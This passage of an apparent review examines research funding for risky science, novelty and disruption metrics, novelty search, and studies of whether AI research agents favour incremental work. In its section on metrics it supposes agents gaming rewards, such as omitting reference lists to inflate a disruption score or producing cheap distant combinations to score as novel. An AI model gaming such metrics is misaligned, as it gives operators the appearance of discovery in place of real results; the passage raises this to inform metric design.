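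About a quarter of the awardees said that they had missed their original aims. Most of them still published without trouble, and some failed projects led to new methods or collaborations. Vingre sees the failures as a sign that the uncertainty was real. A failure rate of a quarter also suggests that the programme took fairly modest risks, because most awardees presumably achieved something close to what they had planned. The wider spread shows that the programme changed which research got money. It doesn't show that Austria got more for its money than it would have from ordinary grants, because a funder could widen the spread just as well by backing more bad projects.

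Economists have fairly good evidence that funders tend to reject bold research, but much weaker evidence that funding it would produce more discoveries. Franzoni and Veugelers note that many risky or novel proposals have no real potential for a breakthrough, and they leave open whether panels more receptive to such proposals would fund more of the ones that do.

### When AI helps to write the proposal

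Applicants' use of AI has begun to affect these decisions. According to Northwestern University's *Chatbots are changing who wins research grants* (2026), Dashun Wang, Yifan Qian and colleagues looked for signs of AI-assisted writing in proposals to NIH and the NSF. At NIH, proposals with stronger signs of it were four percentage points more likely to win funding. The winning proposals led to more papers, but not to a larger number of highly cited papers. At the NSF, AI assistance was not significantly related to funding or the number of papers.

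At both agencies, the AI-assisted proposals resembled recently funded work more closely. Qian suggests that reviewers may favour incremental projects that promise several papers, and that AI helps applicants fit this template. The comparison relied on the proposals' text, so AI may also have made the wording more conventional without changing the ideas. Scientists who use AI more may differ in other ways.

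The NIH result is still a reason for caution about training agents on winning proposals. Reviewers who prefer safe projects selected those proposals, so an agent that learns to imitate the proposals will pick up that preference along with whatever else made them good. It would probably produce more papers without more hits.

### What carries over to agents

The wider spread of outcomes should carry over to AI agents, because it depends on the projects rather than on who does them, but how far it carries over is less certain. About a quarter of the Austrian awardees failed to reach their aims, as did 6 of the 21 Pioneers whom evaluators asked. The evidence from funders therefore applies mainly to moderately risky research, and it can neither justify nor rule out assigning agents to problems with a 1% chance of success.

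The case for patient funding applies only partly to AI agents. Human scientists need patient funders because slow projects take time to show results, and because scientists won't propose such projects to a funder who might cut them off. Nintil uses the second reason to criticise a model in which funders get the most breakthroughs by starting many projects and quickly ending the unpromising ones. An agent needn't fear being cut off, so its operators can stop projects early more freely than funders can, where early results predict later ones. Franzoni and Veugelers observe that funding in stages suits projects that can start small and pass quick tests, which are the exception in the natural sciences but common in computing.

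A workflow that averages the ratings of several AI reviewers, or has them discuss an idea until they agree, may reject the same kinds of proposals that human panels reject. The operator can copy the golden ticket by letting any one reviewer send an idea to a first experiment. This works best if the reviewers are different models.

AI agents don't have careers, so an operator needn't copy HHMI's promise of years of income and a gradual end to funding. It is less clear whether the pivot penalty applies to agents. If scientists do worse in a new field because they know less about it, a language model trained on the literature of every field should suffer less, although tools and instructions that its operator tuned for one field may not suit another. If scientists do worse because readers ignore outsiders, agents will face the penalty too, and it will probably be larger.

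HHMI, NIH and the European Research Council all chose whom to fund, so nobody can fully separate the effect of their terms from the quality of the people they picked. Austria's draw randomizes who gets a grant, but not how much failure the funder will accept. An operator could run a cleaner experiment by giving identical copies of an agent the same problems and budget, then randomly assigning each copy a patient or an impatient rule for dropping projects. The operator would have to count every run, including those that produced nothing. Boudreau (2026), in *Field Experiments in the Science of Science*, reviews trials of how people evaluate research and finds that much remains unstudied, especially how funders should combine separate judgments into one decision. He proposes using AI to experiment with the design of evaluation.

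## Can measures of novelty identify a worthwhile long shot?

Operators who want agents to take more long shots need a way to tell the promising ones from the hopeless ones. Novelty metrics are an obvious candidate, because a computer can calculate them for thousands of ideas without an expert's help. Researchers designed these metrics to study published papers, using the work a paper cites, the words in its abstract or the citations it later receives. The NIH grant records showed that novel projects aren't necessarily risky, but several teams have tested whether they are more likely than others to produce very valuable results.

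### Unusual combinations of references

In *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact* (2013), Uzzi, Mukherjee and colleagues treated a paper's reference list as evidence of the knowledge that went into it. They paired up the journals cited by each of 17.9 million papers. They then shuffled the citations at random, without changing how many each paper made or received, to see how often each pair of journals would occur by chance. A pair's z-score is the difference between its real and chance frequencies, in standard deviations. In 1980 the chemistry journal *Tetrahedron* had a z-score of 21.55 with *Experientia*, a conventional pairing, and −17.67 with *Life Sciences*, a very unusual one.

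A paper that cites many journals has many z-scores. Uzzi and colleagues used the median to measure how conventional the paper was overall, and the 10th percentile to check whether it also contained some unusual pairs. The table shows how often papers from the 1990s became hits, meaning they were in the top 5% by citations after eight years.

| | Some unusual pairs | No unusual pairs |
|---|---|---|
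| More conventional overall | 9.11% | 5.82% |
| Less conventional overall | 5.33% | 2.05% |

The most successful papers were mostly conventional, with a few unusual elements. Impact peaked among papers that were more conventional than about 85–95% of the rest. Papers with unusual pairs but no conventional base were hardly more likely to succeed than the average paper, at 5%, and slightly less likely than conventional papers with no unusual pairs. Maximising unusualness would therefore be the wrong goal for an agent.

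Some of this pattern may come from how scientists present their work. Uzzi and colleagues mention that Newton presented the laws of gravitation in accepted geometry, although he had developed them using his new calculus. A reference list can make a strange idea look familiar in the same way.

Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017), in *Bias against Novelty in Science*, used a stricter test. They looked for pairs of journals that no paper since 1980 had cited together, and gave more weight to pairs that were hard to connect. Two journals are easy to connect if other papers tend to cite them with the same third journals. Suppose three other journals are cited 3, 0 and 5 times alongside journal A, and 6, 2 and 3 times alongside journal B. The cosine similarity of these two lists is 0.81, so a paper that cites A and B together for the first time scores 1 − 0.81 = 0.19 for that pair. It would score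 1 if no third journal had been cited with both A and B. A paper's novelty is the sum of its scores for all its new pairs.

Of about 660,000 papers from 2001, 89% cited no new pairs of journals. One of the most novel papers reported how valproic acid, a drug for epilepsy and bipolar disorder, acts on cells. It cited 42 journals, which make 861 pairs, nine of them new. The discovery suggested a possible cancer treatment and led to many further studies.

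Wang and colleagues compared the most novel 1% of papers in each field with papers that had no new pairs, adjusting for field, number of references and number of authors. After 15 years, the highly novel papers had 18% higher odds of being in the top tenth by citations rather than the middle, but also 15% higher odds of being in the bottom tenth. Their odds of being in the top 1% were 57% higher. This is the pattern a supporter of long shots would hope for, but the effect is modest. A paper with a 1% chance of reaching the top 1% would have about a 1.6% chance if it were highly novel.

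Highly novel papers were also slower to gain recognition. They were less likely to be top-cited in the first couple of years and pulled ahead only from the fourth. Their odds of being highly cited by other fields were 95% higher, but they had no significant advantage within their own field. An operator who scored agents on early citations from specialists would therefore penalise the kind of work that the metric identifies.

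The metric also relies partly on later papers. To exclude trivial combinations, Wang and colleagues dropped the least-cited half of journals and counted a new pair only if another paper reused it within three years. An agent choosing its next project can't apply the reuse test, and without it more of the new pairs would be accidental.

Experts don't always agree about novelty, and they can be slow to recognise its value. In *Funding Risky Research*, Franzoni, Stephan and Veugelers (2021) describe Katalin Karikó's 2007 grant application for work on messenger RNA, the molecule behind the first Covid-19 vaccines to win approval. Two reviewers called the proposal novel, a third complained of its "relative lack of novelty", and the panel never discussed it. Two years earlier, Karikó and Drew Weissman had published the discovery that made such vaccines possible. Their paper did not reach 500 citations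 until 2015.

### The disruption index

The disruption index measures whether later researchers cite a paper instead of the work it built on. Russell Funk and Jason Owen-Smith introduced it in 2017. It sorts later papers, usually those of the next five years, into three groups:

- *n*ᵢ papers cite the paper but none of its references
- *n*ⱼ papers cite both the paper and at least one of its references
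- *n*ₖ papers cite at least one of its references but not the paper

The index is then

(*n*ᵢ − *n*ⱼ) / (*n*ᵢ + *n*ⱼ + *n*ₖ)

If the groups contain 60, 20 and 20 papers, the index is (60 − 20)/100 = 0.4. It runs from −1, when everyone who cites the paper also cites its sources, to 1, when nobody cites the sources any more. A score of 0.4 is very high. In one large dataset, the average paper scored 0.04 and the average Nobel-winning paper scored 0.13.

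The index depends heavily on which works a paper cites. Suppose the same paper had also cited a famous textbook, so that 920 later papers cited one of the paper's references without citing the paper itself. The index would fall from 0.4 to 0.04, although the discovery would be the same and just as many people would have used it.

The index can't help an agent choose projects, because nobody can calculate it until years after a paper is published. At most, it could help an operator judge an agent's past choices, and even that is doubtful because researchers disagree about what the index measures.

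The dispute began in 2023, when Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Funk reported in Nature that the average disruptiveness of papers and patents had fallen steeply since the middle of the twentieth century. They analysed about 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents. News outlets covered the result widely, and it came up in Congressional hearings.

Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, traced most of the decline to references missing from the data. A paper with no references scores exactly 1 as soon as anyone cites it, because the second and third groups are empty. The data behind the 2023 study contained about 970,000 papers and 142,000 patents with a score of 1. A bug in the plotting software left these out of the charts, but they still counted towards the averages. Holst and colleagues checked the original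 documents for 100 papers and 100 patents listed without references, and found that 93 of the papers and 98 of the patents did have them. Databases omit references more often for older work, which makes it look more disruptive. Without the papers that score 1, the decline in papers' disruptiveness almost disappears.

Holst and colleagues also shuffled the citations at random, and the decline was nearly the same, which suggests that it didn't depend on what scientists chose to cite.

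Park, Leahey and Funk (2025), in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, replied that disruptiveness still declines after the correction. After removing every paper without references from their critics' preferred database, they found that average disruptiveness fell by 15.5 percentile points between 1945 and 2010. When they applied the critics' regression to their own data, the index for papers fell by 0.082, almost as much as the gap between an average paper and a Nobel-winning one. They also argued that the shuffling test was misleading because it preserves *n*ₖ, and a version of the index without that term stays flat in the shuffled data but declines in the real data.

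Park and colleagues' most damaging finding was about the critics' database, SciSciNet. About a fifth of the works they could classify weren't research, and the sample included 456 *For Dummies* guides and the *Captain Underpants* children's books, which have no references. Of the 100 papers whose originals the critics had checked, Park and colleagues found 48 in Web of Science, the database they had used in their original study. It listed the references correctly for 45, and the original study had excluded the other three. They add that some papers really have no references because they opened a new field, such as Dennis Gabor's paper introducing holography.

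Nature published the critique on 12 August 2026, alongside a reply, under a new, milder title, *Dataset artefacts can partially drive the measured decline in disruption*. Vincent Ginis, who led the research, told VUB, his university in Brussels, that the correction doesn't show that science is becoming more groundbreaking. INSEAD, the business school where Park works, quotes Funk as saying the finding "holds every time". According to The Economist's *Maybe scientific progress isn't slowing after all*, the critics say they reconstructed the Web of Science data and got the same result, while Funk says they reconstructed it improperly.

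Missing references don't explain the whole decline, but even the rest may not reflect a change in science. In *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (2024), Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli argue that the average score should fall over time simply because scientists publish more work and have more to cite. According to The Economist, their reanalysis suggests that disruptiveness may even have risen between 2005 and 2015. Park and colleagues answer that other researchers have found a decline with measures that don't use citations, such as text analysis. How much of the decline is real remains unsettled.

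Both sides agree that a paper without recorded references gets the top score once it is cited a single time. An agent rewarded for disruption could exploit this by leaving out its reference list. Larrègue and Gingras (2026) object to the index more generally in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*. They criticise a recent paper in *Science* that used the index to argue that scientists become less disruptive with age, and linked the decline to the absence of mandatory retirement.

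### New words and distances between texts

Text-based metrics measure novelty from a paper's words instead of its citations. In *Beyond Citations*, Arts, Melluso and Veugelers (2025) searched the titles and abstracts of 75 million papers for words, phrases and combinations of them that had never appeared before. The paper that introduced the transistor, for example, was the first to use the word. The researchers also counted how many later papers reused each new term, which shows whether an idea caught on.

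Arts and colleagues also measured novelty with text embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that are similar for texts about similar things. They scored each paper by its distance from the most similar paper of the previous five years, calculated as one minus the cosine similarity of the two embeddings. Most studies of AI-generated ideas use some form of embedding distance. It needs no citations and accounts for synonyms, and an agent can calculate it for an idea that exists only as a paragraph.

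Arts and colleagues tested these metrics on 584 papers that had led to Nobel Prizes. They matched each with a paper from the same journal, year and, where possible, subfield, and tried to predict which papers had led to the prize. The table shows the AUC, which is the chance that a model ranks a random Nobel paper above a random comparison paper. Guessing would give 0.5. Every model also used background details such as the length of the abstract and the number of references.

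| Added to the background details | Available | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | At publication | 0.708 |
| Unusual journal pairs (Uzzi) | At publication | 0.708 |
| First-time journal pairs (Wang) | At publication | 0.708 |
| Embedding distance | At publication | 0.709 |
| New phrases | At publication | 0.764 |
| All five text metrics | At publication | 0.775 |
| Disruption index | Years later | 0.721 |
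| Reuse of new phrases | Years later | 0.794 |

New phrases helped distinguish the two groups, while unusual journal pairs and embedding distance added almost nothing. Without the adjustments, first-time journal pairs did separate the groups, but embedding distance still did not. Embedding distance is the easiest metric to apply to an agent's ideas, but it was among the least successful in this test. It can still pick out some important papers. For example, the paper that introduced simulated annealing, a widely used optimisation method, scored in the top 1%.

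Even the result for new phrases would help only modestly in choosing projects. Half of the papers in the test were Nobel papers, compared with 70% of the papers this model picked, so the model was about 2.3 times as likely to pick a Nobel paper as a comparison paper. If it did equally well on a pool of ideas of which 1% would succeed, about 2.3% of its picks would succeed. Using the background details alone would bring the figure to 1.9%, and an agent could change most of those details without improving the idea.

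The test also differs from the choice an agent faces. The comparison papers were published research, often in leading journals, and some were important themselves, such as the one that introduced the "midinfrared quantum cascade laser". Arts and colleagues also ignored any term that appeared only once in the whole literature, so all their new phrases had been reused at least once, though only 1.6% were reused 120 times or more. The metrics also missed some Nobel papers, including those on how cells mark proteins for destruction.

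### Why agents could game these metrics

None of these metrics measures whether an idea is sound. A proposal to treat a disease with a drug that can't reach the affected organ may score as more novel than one that would succeed, because everyone who understood the problem avoided it. Franzoni and Veugelers conclude that novelty, riskiness and interdisciplinarity are each neither necessary nor sufficient for a breakthrough. Wang and colleagues point out that many breakthroughs come from a series of incremental studies that follow a novel idea, and others from a new instrument or an unexpected observation.

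The link between novelty and impact is probably weaker for agents than for scientists. A scientist who combines two distant fields has to learn something about both, spend months on the work and convince referees, so a new combination in a published paper is a sign that somebody who knew the subject thought it was worth the effort. An agent can combine glacier flow with error-correcting codes in a second, and get a high score for distance before anyone has checked whether one is relevant to the other. If the operator rewards the agent for distance, it will probably learn to produce such combinations, since they are much easier to find than good ideas.

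Embedding distance is more useful for detecting repetition. An agent that is about to redo a finished study should usually stop, and embeddings can often detect the overlap. An operator can also compare current projects so that a hundred copies of a model don't all try the same approach. But the filter should screen out work that repeats existing results, not work on familiar questions. A new attempt on a famous conjecture may be the long shot most worth taking, even if it reads much like the last fifty attempts.

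### Searching for novelty alone

In *Abandoning Objectives* (2011), Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley argued for pursuing novelty for its own sake. Their algorithm, novelty search, rewards a candidate only for behaving differently from earlier candidates, not for getting closer to a goal.

In their best-known experiment, a small neural network steers a simulated robot through a maze. An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of such networks, lets the highest-scoring ones reproduce with random changes, and repeats. The usual method would score each network by how close its robot gets to the exit. Novelty search instead works as follows:

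1. Run each network for a fixed time and record where its robot ends up.
2. Compare that end point with those of the current population and of an archive of earlier robots, and find the *k* nearest.
3. Score the network by its average distance from them: (1/*k*) × (*d*₁ + *d*₂ + … + *d*ₖ).
4. Let the highest-scoring networks reproduce, and add the end points that are new enough to the archive.

The search stops if a robot happens to reach the exit. In the harder of two mazes, several dead ends bring the robot near the exit, and the real route first leads away from it. Lehman and Stanley ran each method 40 times, with up to 250,000 trials per run. Novelty search solved this maze in 39 runs, compared with 3 for rewarding closeness to the exit and 4 for choosing parents at random.

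The search for the exit failed because it rewarded robots for entering dead ends close to the exit. Any change that took them back out lowered their score, and a keep-or-discard loop gets stuck in the same way. Novelty search stops rewarding a dead end once a few robots have been there. Later robots have to get around more walls to end up somewhere new, and the networks that can do so become the starting point for going further.

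Stanley and Lehman extended the argument to research in *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* (2015). One of their examples comes from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked. Stanley bred a picture of a car from one that looked like an alien face. Someone who had set out to breed a car would have discarded the face. In their view, the steps towards a great discovery seldom resemble the discovery, so people who fund only what looks like progress towards it will reject the steps they need.

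Some research meets this condition. Copernicus's model, for example, was less accurate at first. Incremental problems are less likely to meet it, because a better score usually means that the agent is getting closer to a solution. Novelty search is therefore most attractive for problems where ordinary feedback is least reliable, which include many long shots.

The maze had other helpful features that research often lacks. Novelty search measured what each robot did, not how unusual its network looked, so a robot could earn a high score only by getting somewhere new, which the walls made difficult. Embedding distance measures how unusual an idea's description is before anyone has tried the idea, so an agent can earn the reward without facing the difficulties of carrying it out.

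The maze was also enclosed, which limited where robots could end up. When Lehman and Stanley removed part of the outer wall, robots could keep finding new end points by wandering off into empty space. Novelty search then almost always failed, and did not do significantly better than the search for the exit. Ideas written in words are more like the open maze, because there is always another odd combination to try. Formal proofs have the same problem even though a computer can check them, since an agent could keep proving new, pointless theorems forever.

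Each trial also took little time, and the experimenters could recognize a solution. An agent that writes programs can come close to these conditions. It can run thousands of versions and compare what they do, such as how much memory they use or which test cases they solve, and a benchmark will show when one succeeds. A biology agent that needs three months of laboratory work for each trial can't search this way, although it might in a good simulation.

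Lehman and Stanley also tested a compromise that counts a candidate's novelty only if the candidate meets a minimum requirement. In two maze experiments, this version found solutions more consistently than either pure novelty search or a search for the goal. Fujimura's question-selecting agent treats feasibility similarly, but the agent does the rating itself, before any test. A stricter rule would count an idea's novelty only after a pilot experiment's result had been replicated.

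## Do current agents favour incremental work, and why?

Embedding distance can show how closely agents follow existing work and how much they repeat one another, and researchers have measured both for hundreds of thousands of agent-generated ideas. But embedding distance is a poor guide to which ideas are good, and how likely the ideas are to succeed is harder to measure because hardly anyone has carried them out.

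### Ideas from the same starting papers

In *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, Tang and Yang (2026) gave agents sets of five related papers and asked for a new idea from each set. They combined five agent frameworks, from a single prompt to a version of Co-Scientist's tournament, with five language models. The agents produced 219,655 usable ideas in 155 research areas across 12 fields. Every framework told the agent to be novel, and all but the single prompt let it search for more papers.

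| Measure | Agents' ideas | Human papers |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth (average distance between two ideas in the same area) | 0.554 | 0.599 |
| Distance from the starting papers | 0.322 | 0.410 |
| Share of the next year's most common topics covered | 28.5% | 36.5% |

The breadth measure uses the starting papers themselves as the human papers. The other two measures use later papers that cited at least one of them.

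The gap in breadth is small, but it appeared in every field except mathematics. The gap in distance is larger, though the comparison probably exaggerates it, because a later paper counts even if it cites one starting paper in passing and is about something else, whereas the agent had to base its idea on all five. The topic measure uses the 10% of keywords that were most frequent in the field a year later, so an agent that worked on neglected problems would score badly. A low score suggests that agents are poor at anticipating popular topics, not necessarily that they are timid.

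Tang and Yang also examined problem choice more directly, by having a language model separate each idea into a question and a method. Only 10.5% of the ideas contained a question that was absent from the starting papers, while 90.4% used a new method. The agents mostly kept the question and changed how to answer it. That can still be ambitious, since a new method for an old conjecture may be a long shot.

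The agents' instructions may explain some of this. AIScientist was told to propose creative ideas, but nothing an academic laboratory couldn't afford. Agent Laboratory was told to produce an idea "unlike anything seen before" and also a very simple experiment. Its ideas were the furthest from the starting papers, at 0.382, but they were also more alike than those of any other framework. This is probably because it was told to specify which machine-learning models to use, whatever the field. A plan to apply machine learning to forest governance is far from the forestry literature but similar to other plans to apply machine learning.

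Four of the five models were small open models (8 to 35 billion parameters). The fifth, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, accounted for only 2,400 of the 232,800 runs. Its ideas were the least varied (0.518, against 0.585 for the matching human papers), although they were similar to papers that were cited about as often as the human follow-up work. This result doesn't suggest that a stronger model explores more widely, but it is weak evidence about models released since.

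### Proposals against what people did next

*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents propose what researchers go on to do. Six language models wrote proposals based on the literature published up to the end of 2025 in four areas of computer science. The study compared more than 90,000 proposals with the papers that people in those areas published between January and August 2026.

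One score compares the works a proposal and a paper cite. If each cites 30 works and 10 are the same, they cite 50 different works in total, so their similarity is 10/50, or 0.2. The other score compares ideas. A language model breaks each idea into five parts (type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan) and identifies which parts of a human paper's idea match those of a proposal. Rarer matches count for more.

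The human level is how well the 2026 human papers match one another. The agents reached about 26% of that level on sources and 18% on ideas. The human papers scored only 10–14% on shared ideas, so the agents scored about 2%. The agents' proposals matched the human papers on problems and motivations far more often than on approaches and plans. Having the agents produce as many proposals as there were human papers, up to 17 times more than in the main test, raised the scores only slightly.

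Matching what people did is a doubtful test for long shots. A group of agents that copied a scientific community perfectly would also copy its caution, such as the caution Foster and colleagues found in biomedicine. A brilliant proposal would score nothing if nobody else had thought of it. A proposal would also score nothing if people were already working on it but couldn't finish by August, or if they had tried it without success and never published.

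The matching scores don't track quality either. Llama 4 Scout, the oldest model, matched the most human ideas, but expert reviewers gave its proposals the lowest ratings. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had some of the lowest matching scores, yet reviewers rated its proposals above the human papers for soundness and contribution. The reviewers saw only 16 proposals from each model, so the ranking is rough.

Zhong and colleagues anticipated part of this objection and checked whether the unmatched proposals were overlooked opportunities. Eleven reviewers rated 192 proposals and papers without knowing which were which. The table gives average ratings on a scale from 0 to 100.

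| | Contribution | Expected success |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals that matched a paper | 45.5 | 54.2 |
| Proposals that matched none | 45.1 | 46.6 |
| Papers that matched a proposal | 53.5 | 69.0 |
| Papers that matched none | 54.5 | 72.4 |

A long shot can make up for a low chance of success by contributing more if it works, but reviewers rated the unmatched proposals as less likely to work than the matched ones and no more valuable. That makes them worse projects rather than bolder ones. The comparison with human papers is less fair, because people had already carried out that research and thought the results worth publishing. Reviewers also guessed that 86% of the proposals and 39% of the papers came from AI, and that suspicion may have lowered their ratings. None of the six models was a leading company's strongest.

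### The same kind of idea again and again

In *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) studied what kinds of ideas models produce. They took 11,683 papers from machine-learning conferences and *Nature Communications* and identified the four to eight earlier papers that had probably inspired each one. They gave nine models the titles and abstracts of those earlier papers and had each model propose an idea. They then used another model to label the motive and method of every idea, in both the papers and the models' output.

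Models proposed connecting existing work much more often than people did. Between 47% and 64% of the models' ideas started from a gap between separate lines of work, compared with 12% of the human ideas. Between 22.5% and 38.7% used synthesis as their main method, compared with 5.1% of the human ideas. In a closer analysis of two models, "integrate" was the main verb in 34% of one-sentence summaries of their ideas and in 2% of the human ones. People were about ten times as likely to propose replacing one component with another.

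The prompt asked models to find gaps across several papers, which encourages them to make connections. But the preference remained when Chen and colleagues tried other wordings. When two of the models read the full papers instead of the abstracts, their ideas moved slightly further from the human pattern.

This is good evidence that models repeat themselves but weaker evidence that they are cautious. Connecting two fields can be a long shot, and replacing one component of a method is often routine. An operator with a thousand agents should worry about the repetition anyway, because similar ideas are likely to fail together.

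### One agent, one hundred experiments

Tests of single ideas can't show how an agent behaves over weeks of work. For *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, Aon Safdar and Mohamed Saadeldin followed one agent for about ten weeks. It ran roughly 100 experiments, using about 2,400 GPU-hours. People set the question and stepped in at a few points, but the agent chose every experiment.

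Its task was to improve an unusual image-recognition network. Most vision transformers compare different regions of an image, but this one could compare only channels, the separate features it computes across the whole image. Safdar and Saadeldin chose the problem partly because standard recipes wouldn't apply.

The agent started with CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes. The original network classified 69.7% of them correctly. The agent's first change raised this to 91.1%, which was about 80% of the 27 points it eventually gained. That change added a feedforward layer, which ordinary transformers already have. The large gain therefore came from repairing an omission in a weak starting design, and it is not strong evidence of heavy-tailed payoffs.

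Progress then slowed sharply:

| Experiments | Changes kept | Average gain per kept change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | 4 of 6 | 5.71 |
| 7–13 | 5 of 7 | 0.32 |
| 14–42 | 6 of 29 | 0.17 |

During the plateau, the agent continued to adjust settings such as the learning rate. The last change it kept in this phase gained 0.01 percentage points, or one more correct image in 10,000. Each change was tested with only one training run, so a difference that small could easily be luck.

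The plateau ended when people gave the agent access to the literature, let it change the code more freely and told it to look for new mechanisms. The share of its experiments that changed code rose from 5% to 76%, and accuracy rose from 95.1% to 96.6%. Because the three changes were made together, it is impossible to tell which mattered most. The agent's caution was also only part of the reason for the plateau, since a network that is already 95% accurate has little room to improve.

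### How the rule makes an agent look timid

Safdar and Saadeldin attribute the agent's incremental choices mainly to the hill-climbing built into its keep-or-discard rule. The agent also had only one working copy of the network, so it couldn't develop a second design alongside the first.

The rule would lead to incremental work even if the agent had no preference for small steps. Suppose an agent proposes 20 small changes and 20 bold ones. About seven of the small changes raise the score at once, but only one of the bold ones does, because their first versions are rough. The loop keeps only these changes. The agent would look cautious to anyone who saw only the kept changes, and every later proposal would have to build on a design made almost entirely of small changes.

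Under the rule, the agent also judges an idea only by its result in the setting where the agent happens to try it. On CIFAR-10, accuracy rose by 0.68 points when the agent switched off two techniques that blend training images, but on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, it rose by 0.77 points when the agent switched one of them back on in a mild form. The agent revisited such settings only after people told it to re-tune the training for the new data.

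The rule doesn't account for all of the agent's caution. After a prominent bold attempt failed, the agent made several small proposals in a row, even though its instructions allowed another bold one, and it didn't return to bold ideas until people prompted it. In the last phase, on the much larger ImageNet collection, the agent found a change that added 0.26 points. Its next five experiments were all variations on that change, and all five failed. During this stretch it wrote that it planned to "pivot to a fundamentally different operator family", but its next experiment was another variation. It eventually tried a different kind of operation, which also failed.

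Safdar and Saadeldin attribute both this remaining caution and the agent's habit of citing the same well-known papers to the model itself. The workflow may have contributed to both. The agent had to start each session by reading a log of earlier experiments, including its failures, and from the second phase it had to cite a published result for each idea or declare that it had none. Some caution after a bold attempt fails is also sensible, because the failure is evidence about the next attempt. These findings come from one run of one agent on one problem, and the researchers judged, rather than measured, which effects came from the workflow and which from the model.

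### A loop that stopped drifting

A team at the California Institute of Technology used a loop modelled on Karpathy's to improve how a simulated four-legged robot finds its way between obstacles. This loop also drifted towards refining its best design. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) describe its replacement in *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift*, a paper for a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML. Before each experiment, the agent must write down what it expects and which result would prove it wrong, and it can't edit this afterwards.

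Zhang and colleagues ran the new system twice, once with access to *kkanbu*, a searchable record of one researcher's preferences about what is worth studying. Neither version drifted. In both, roughly three quarters of the completed experiments contradicted the agent's own predictions, and the agent recorded them as failures even when the score had improved. For example, it recorded a 2.6-point gain as a failure because it had predicted at least 3.

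The version without *kkanbu* produced the best trained controller by following up on two failed experiments. Analysis of them suggested that the problem was in the demonstrations the robot learned from. The program that generated these demonstrations turned to avoid obstacles but never stepped sideways in about 8.65 million recorded moments. The agent added sidestepping and braking to the demonstrations and retrained the controller, and the score rose to 91.0, 12 points above its starting reference. A keep-or-discard loop would have discarded both failed experiments and the lessons drawn from them.

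*Kkanbu* didn't clearly raise scores, but it widened the search. The version that used it ran five experiments on adjusting the robot's behaviour after training, while none of the other version's 34 experiments tried this. Different researchers operated the two versions, which may explain some of the difference. The study also didn't run the old loop under the same conditions, so the claim that better records stopped the drift rests on the team's memory of an earlier system.

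### Workflow, training or familiar literature

The workflow clearly matters. An agent that may keep only immediate improvements will produce a series of small ones, and on FML-bench the keep-or-discard loop did worst where small changes rarely helped. But the workflow can't be the whole explanation, because when Chen and colleagues asked models for single ideas, without any such loop, the models still fell back on one kind of idea.

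Training may have taught models to prefer ideas that are easy to defend. Developers reward models for answers that people or automatic graders approve of, and a sensible combination of two existing methods seldom looks wrong. When Chen and colleagues switched on the "thinking" mode of Qwen3-8B, in which the model reasons at length before it answers, the share of ideas that began from a gap between lines of work rose from 50% to 71%. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it rose from 52% to 59%. These increases are consistent with models using the extra time to settle on something safe, but they don't show whether training caused the preference, because nobody compared the same model before and after training.

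Models may also rely on the literature most familiar to them. Most have been trained on much the same text, which would explain why these two models' ideas resembled each other more than either set resembled the human ideas. If so, an agent could favour incremental work because it recalls well-known papers most easily, without being averse to risk.

Safdar and Saadeldin suggest running several workflows on the same problem. That would show how much the workflow matters, but it wouldn't separate training from familiar literature. An experiment that could do so would vary all three:

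- **Workflow:** a keep-or-discard loop, or one that keeps several designs alive and reserves every fifth experiment for an untried mechanism.
- **Training:** a model that has only learned to follow instructions, or the same model after its developers have also rewarded it for successful results.
- **Literature:** a search tool that returns the most-cited relevant papers, or one that returns relevant papers few people have cited.

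This gives eight combinations, each needing many runs. Before the agent tried a proposal, judges who didn't know which combination it came from would rate its chance of success and potential value, so the loop's filtering couldn't distort the result. To test caution after failure, the experimenters could start some runs with a log in which a bold idea had just failed, and others with one in which a small idea had failed equally badly. If only the bold failure made the agent more cautious, and the effect was stronger after reward training, that training would be the likely cause. At 2,400 GPU-hours a run, even ten runs per combination would take 192,000 GPU-hours, so the first version of the experiment would need a much smaller problem.

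Operators would know what to fix if they knew the answer. They can change a workflow in an afternoon and a search tool in a week, but only a developer can change how a model is trained.

### Do scientists who use AI crowd together?

Human scientists who adopt AI may narrow their work too. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature* in 2026) analysed 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025. A language model identified about 311,000 that used AI. Scientists who used AI published three times as many papers a year as those who didn't and received almost five times as many citations.

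As a group, though, the AI papers covered a narrower range of topics. Hao and colleagues placed papers in an embedding space and found that random samples of AI papers occupied an area 4.63% narrower than samples of other papers. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22% less likely to cite one another, which suggests that researchers were working on the same popular problems without building on each other's results. Hao and colleagues call this "collective hill-climbing". The amount of AI research a topic attracted was related to how much data was available, but hardly at all to how popular or well funded the topic already was.

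The narrowing is a modest difference between AI papers and other papers. AI papers made up only 0.75% of the total, so science as a whole could hardly have narrowed as much. Most AI papers used older methods such as image classifiers, and the results for language models are preliminary. The study can't show that AI caused the difference, since scientists with plenty of data have more reason to use AI.

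*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026), by contrast, reports that research using AI tends to be more novel and more cited. Both findings could be true, because papers can each be unusual for their field and still cluster around the same few datasets. In *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, Hill and Stein (2026) studied research after AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures. Basic research on proteins whose structure had been unknown grew by 15–40% relative to research on proteins that already had a known structure. They have so far found no such shift in early drug development.

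AlphaFold supplied data on neglected proteins where there had been none, and researchers moved towards studying them. Most AI tools, by contrast, are useful only where data is already plentiful. Research agents are similarly limited, since they work best where an experiment returns a score quickly. Building a dataset or a fast test for a neglected problem may therefore do more to get agents working on it than telling them to be original.

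## What happens when agents attempt hard open problems

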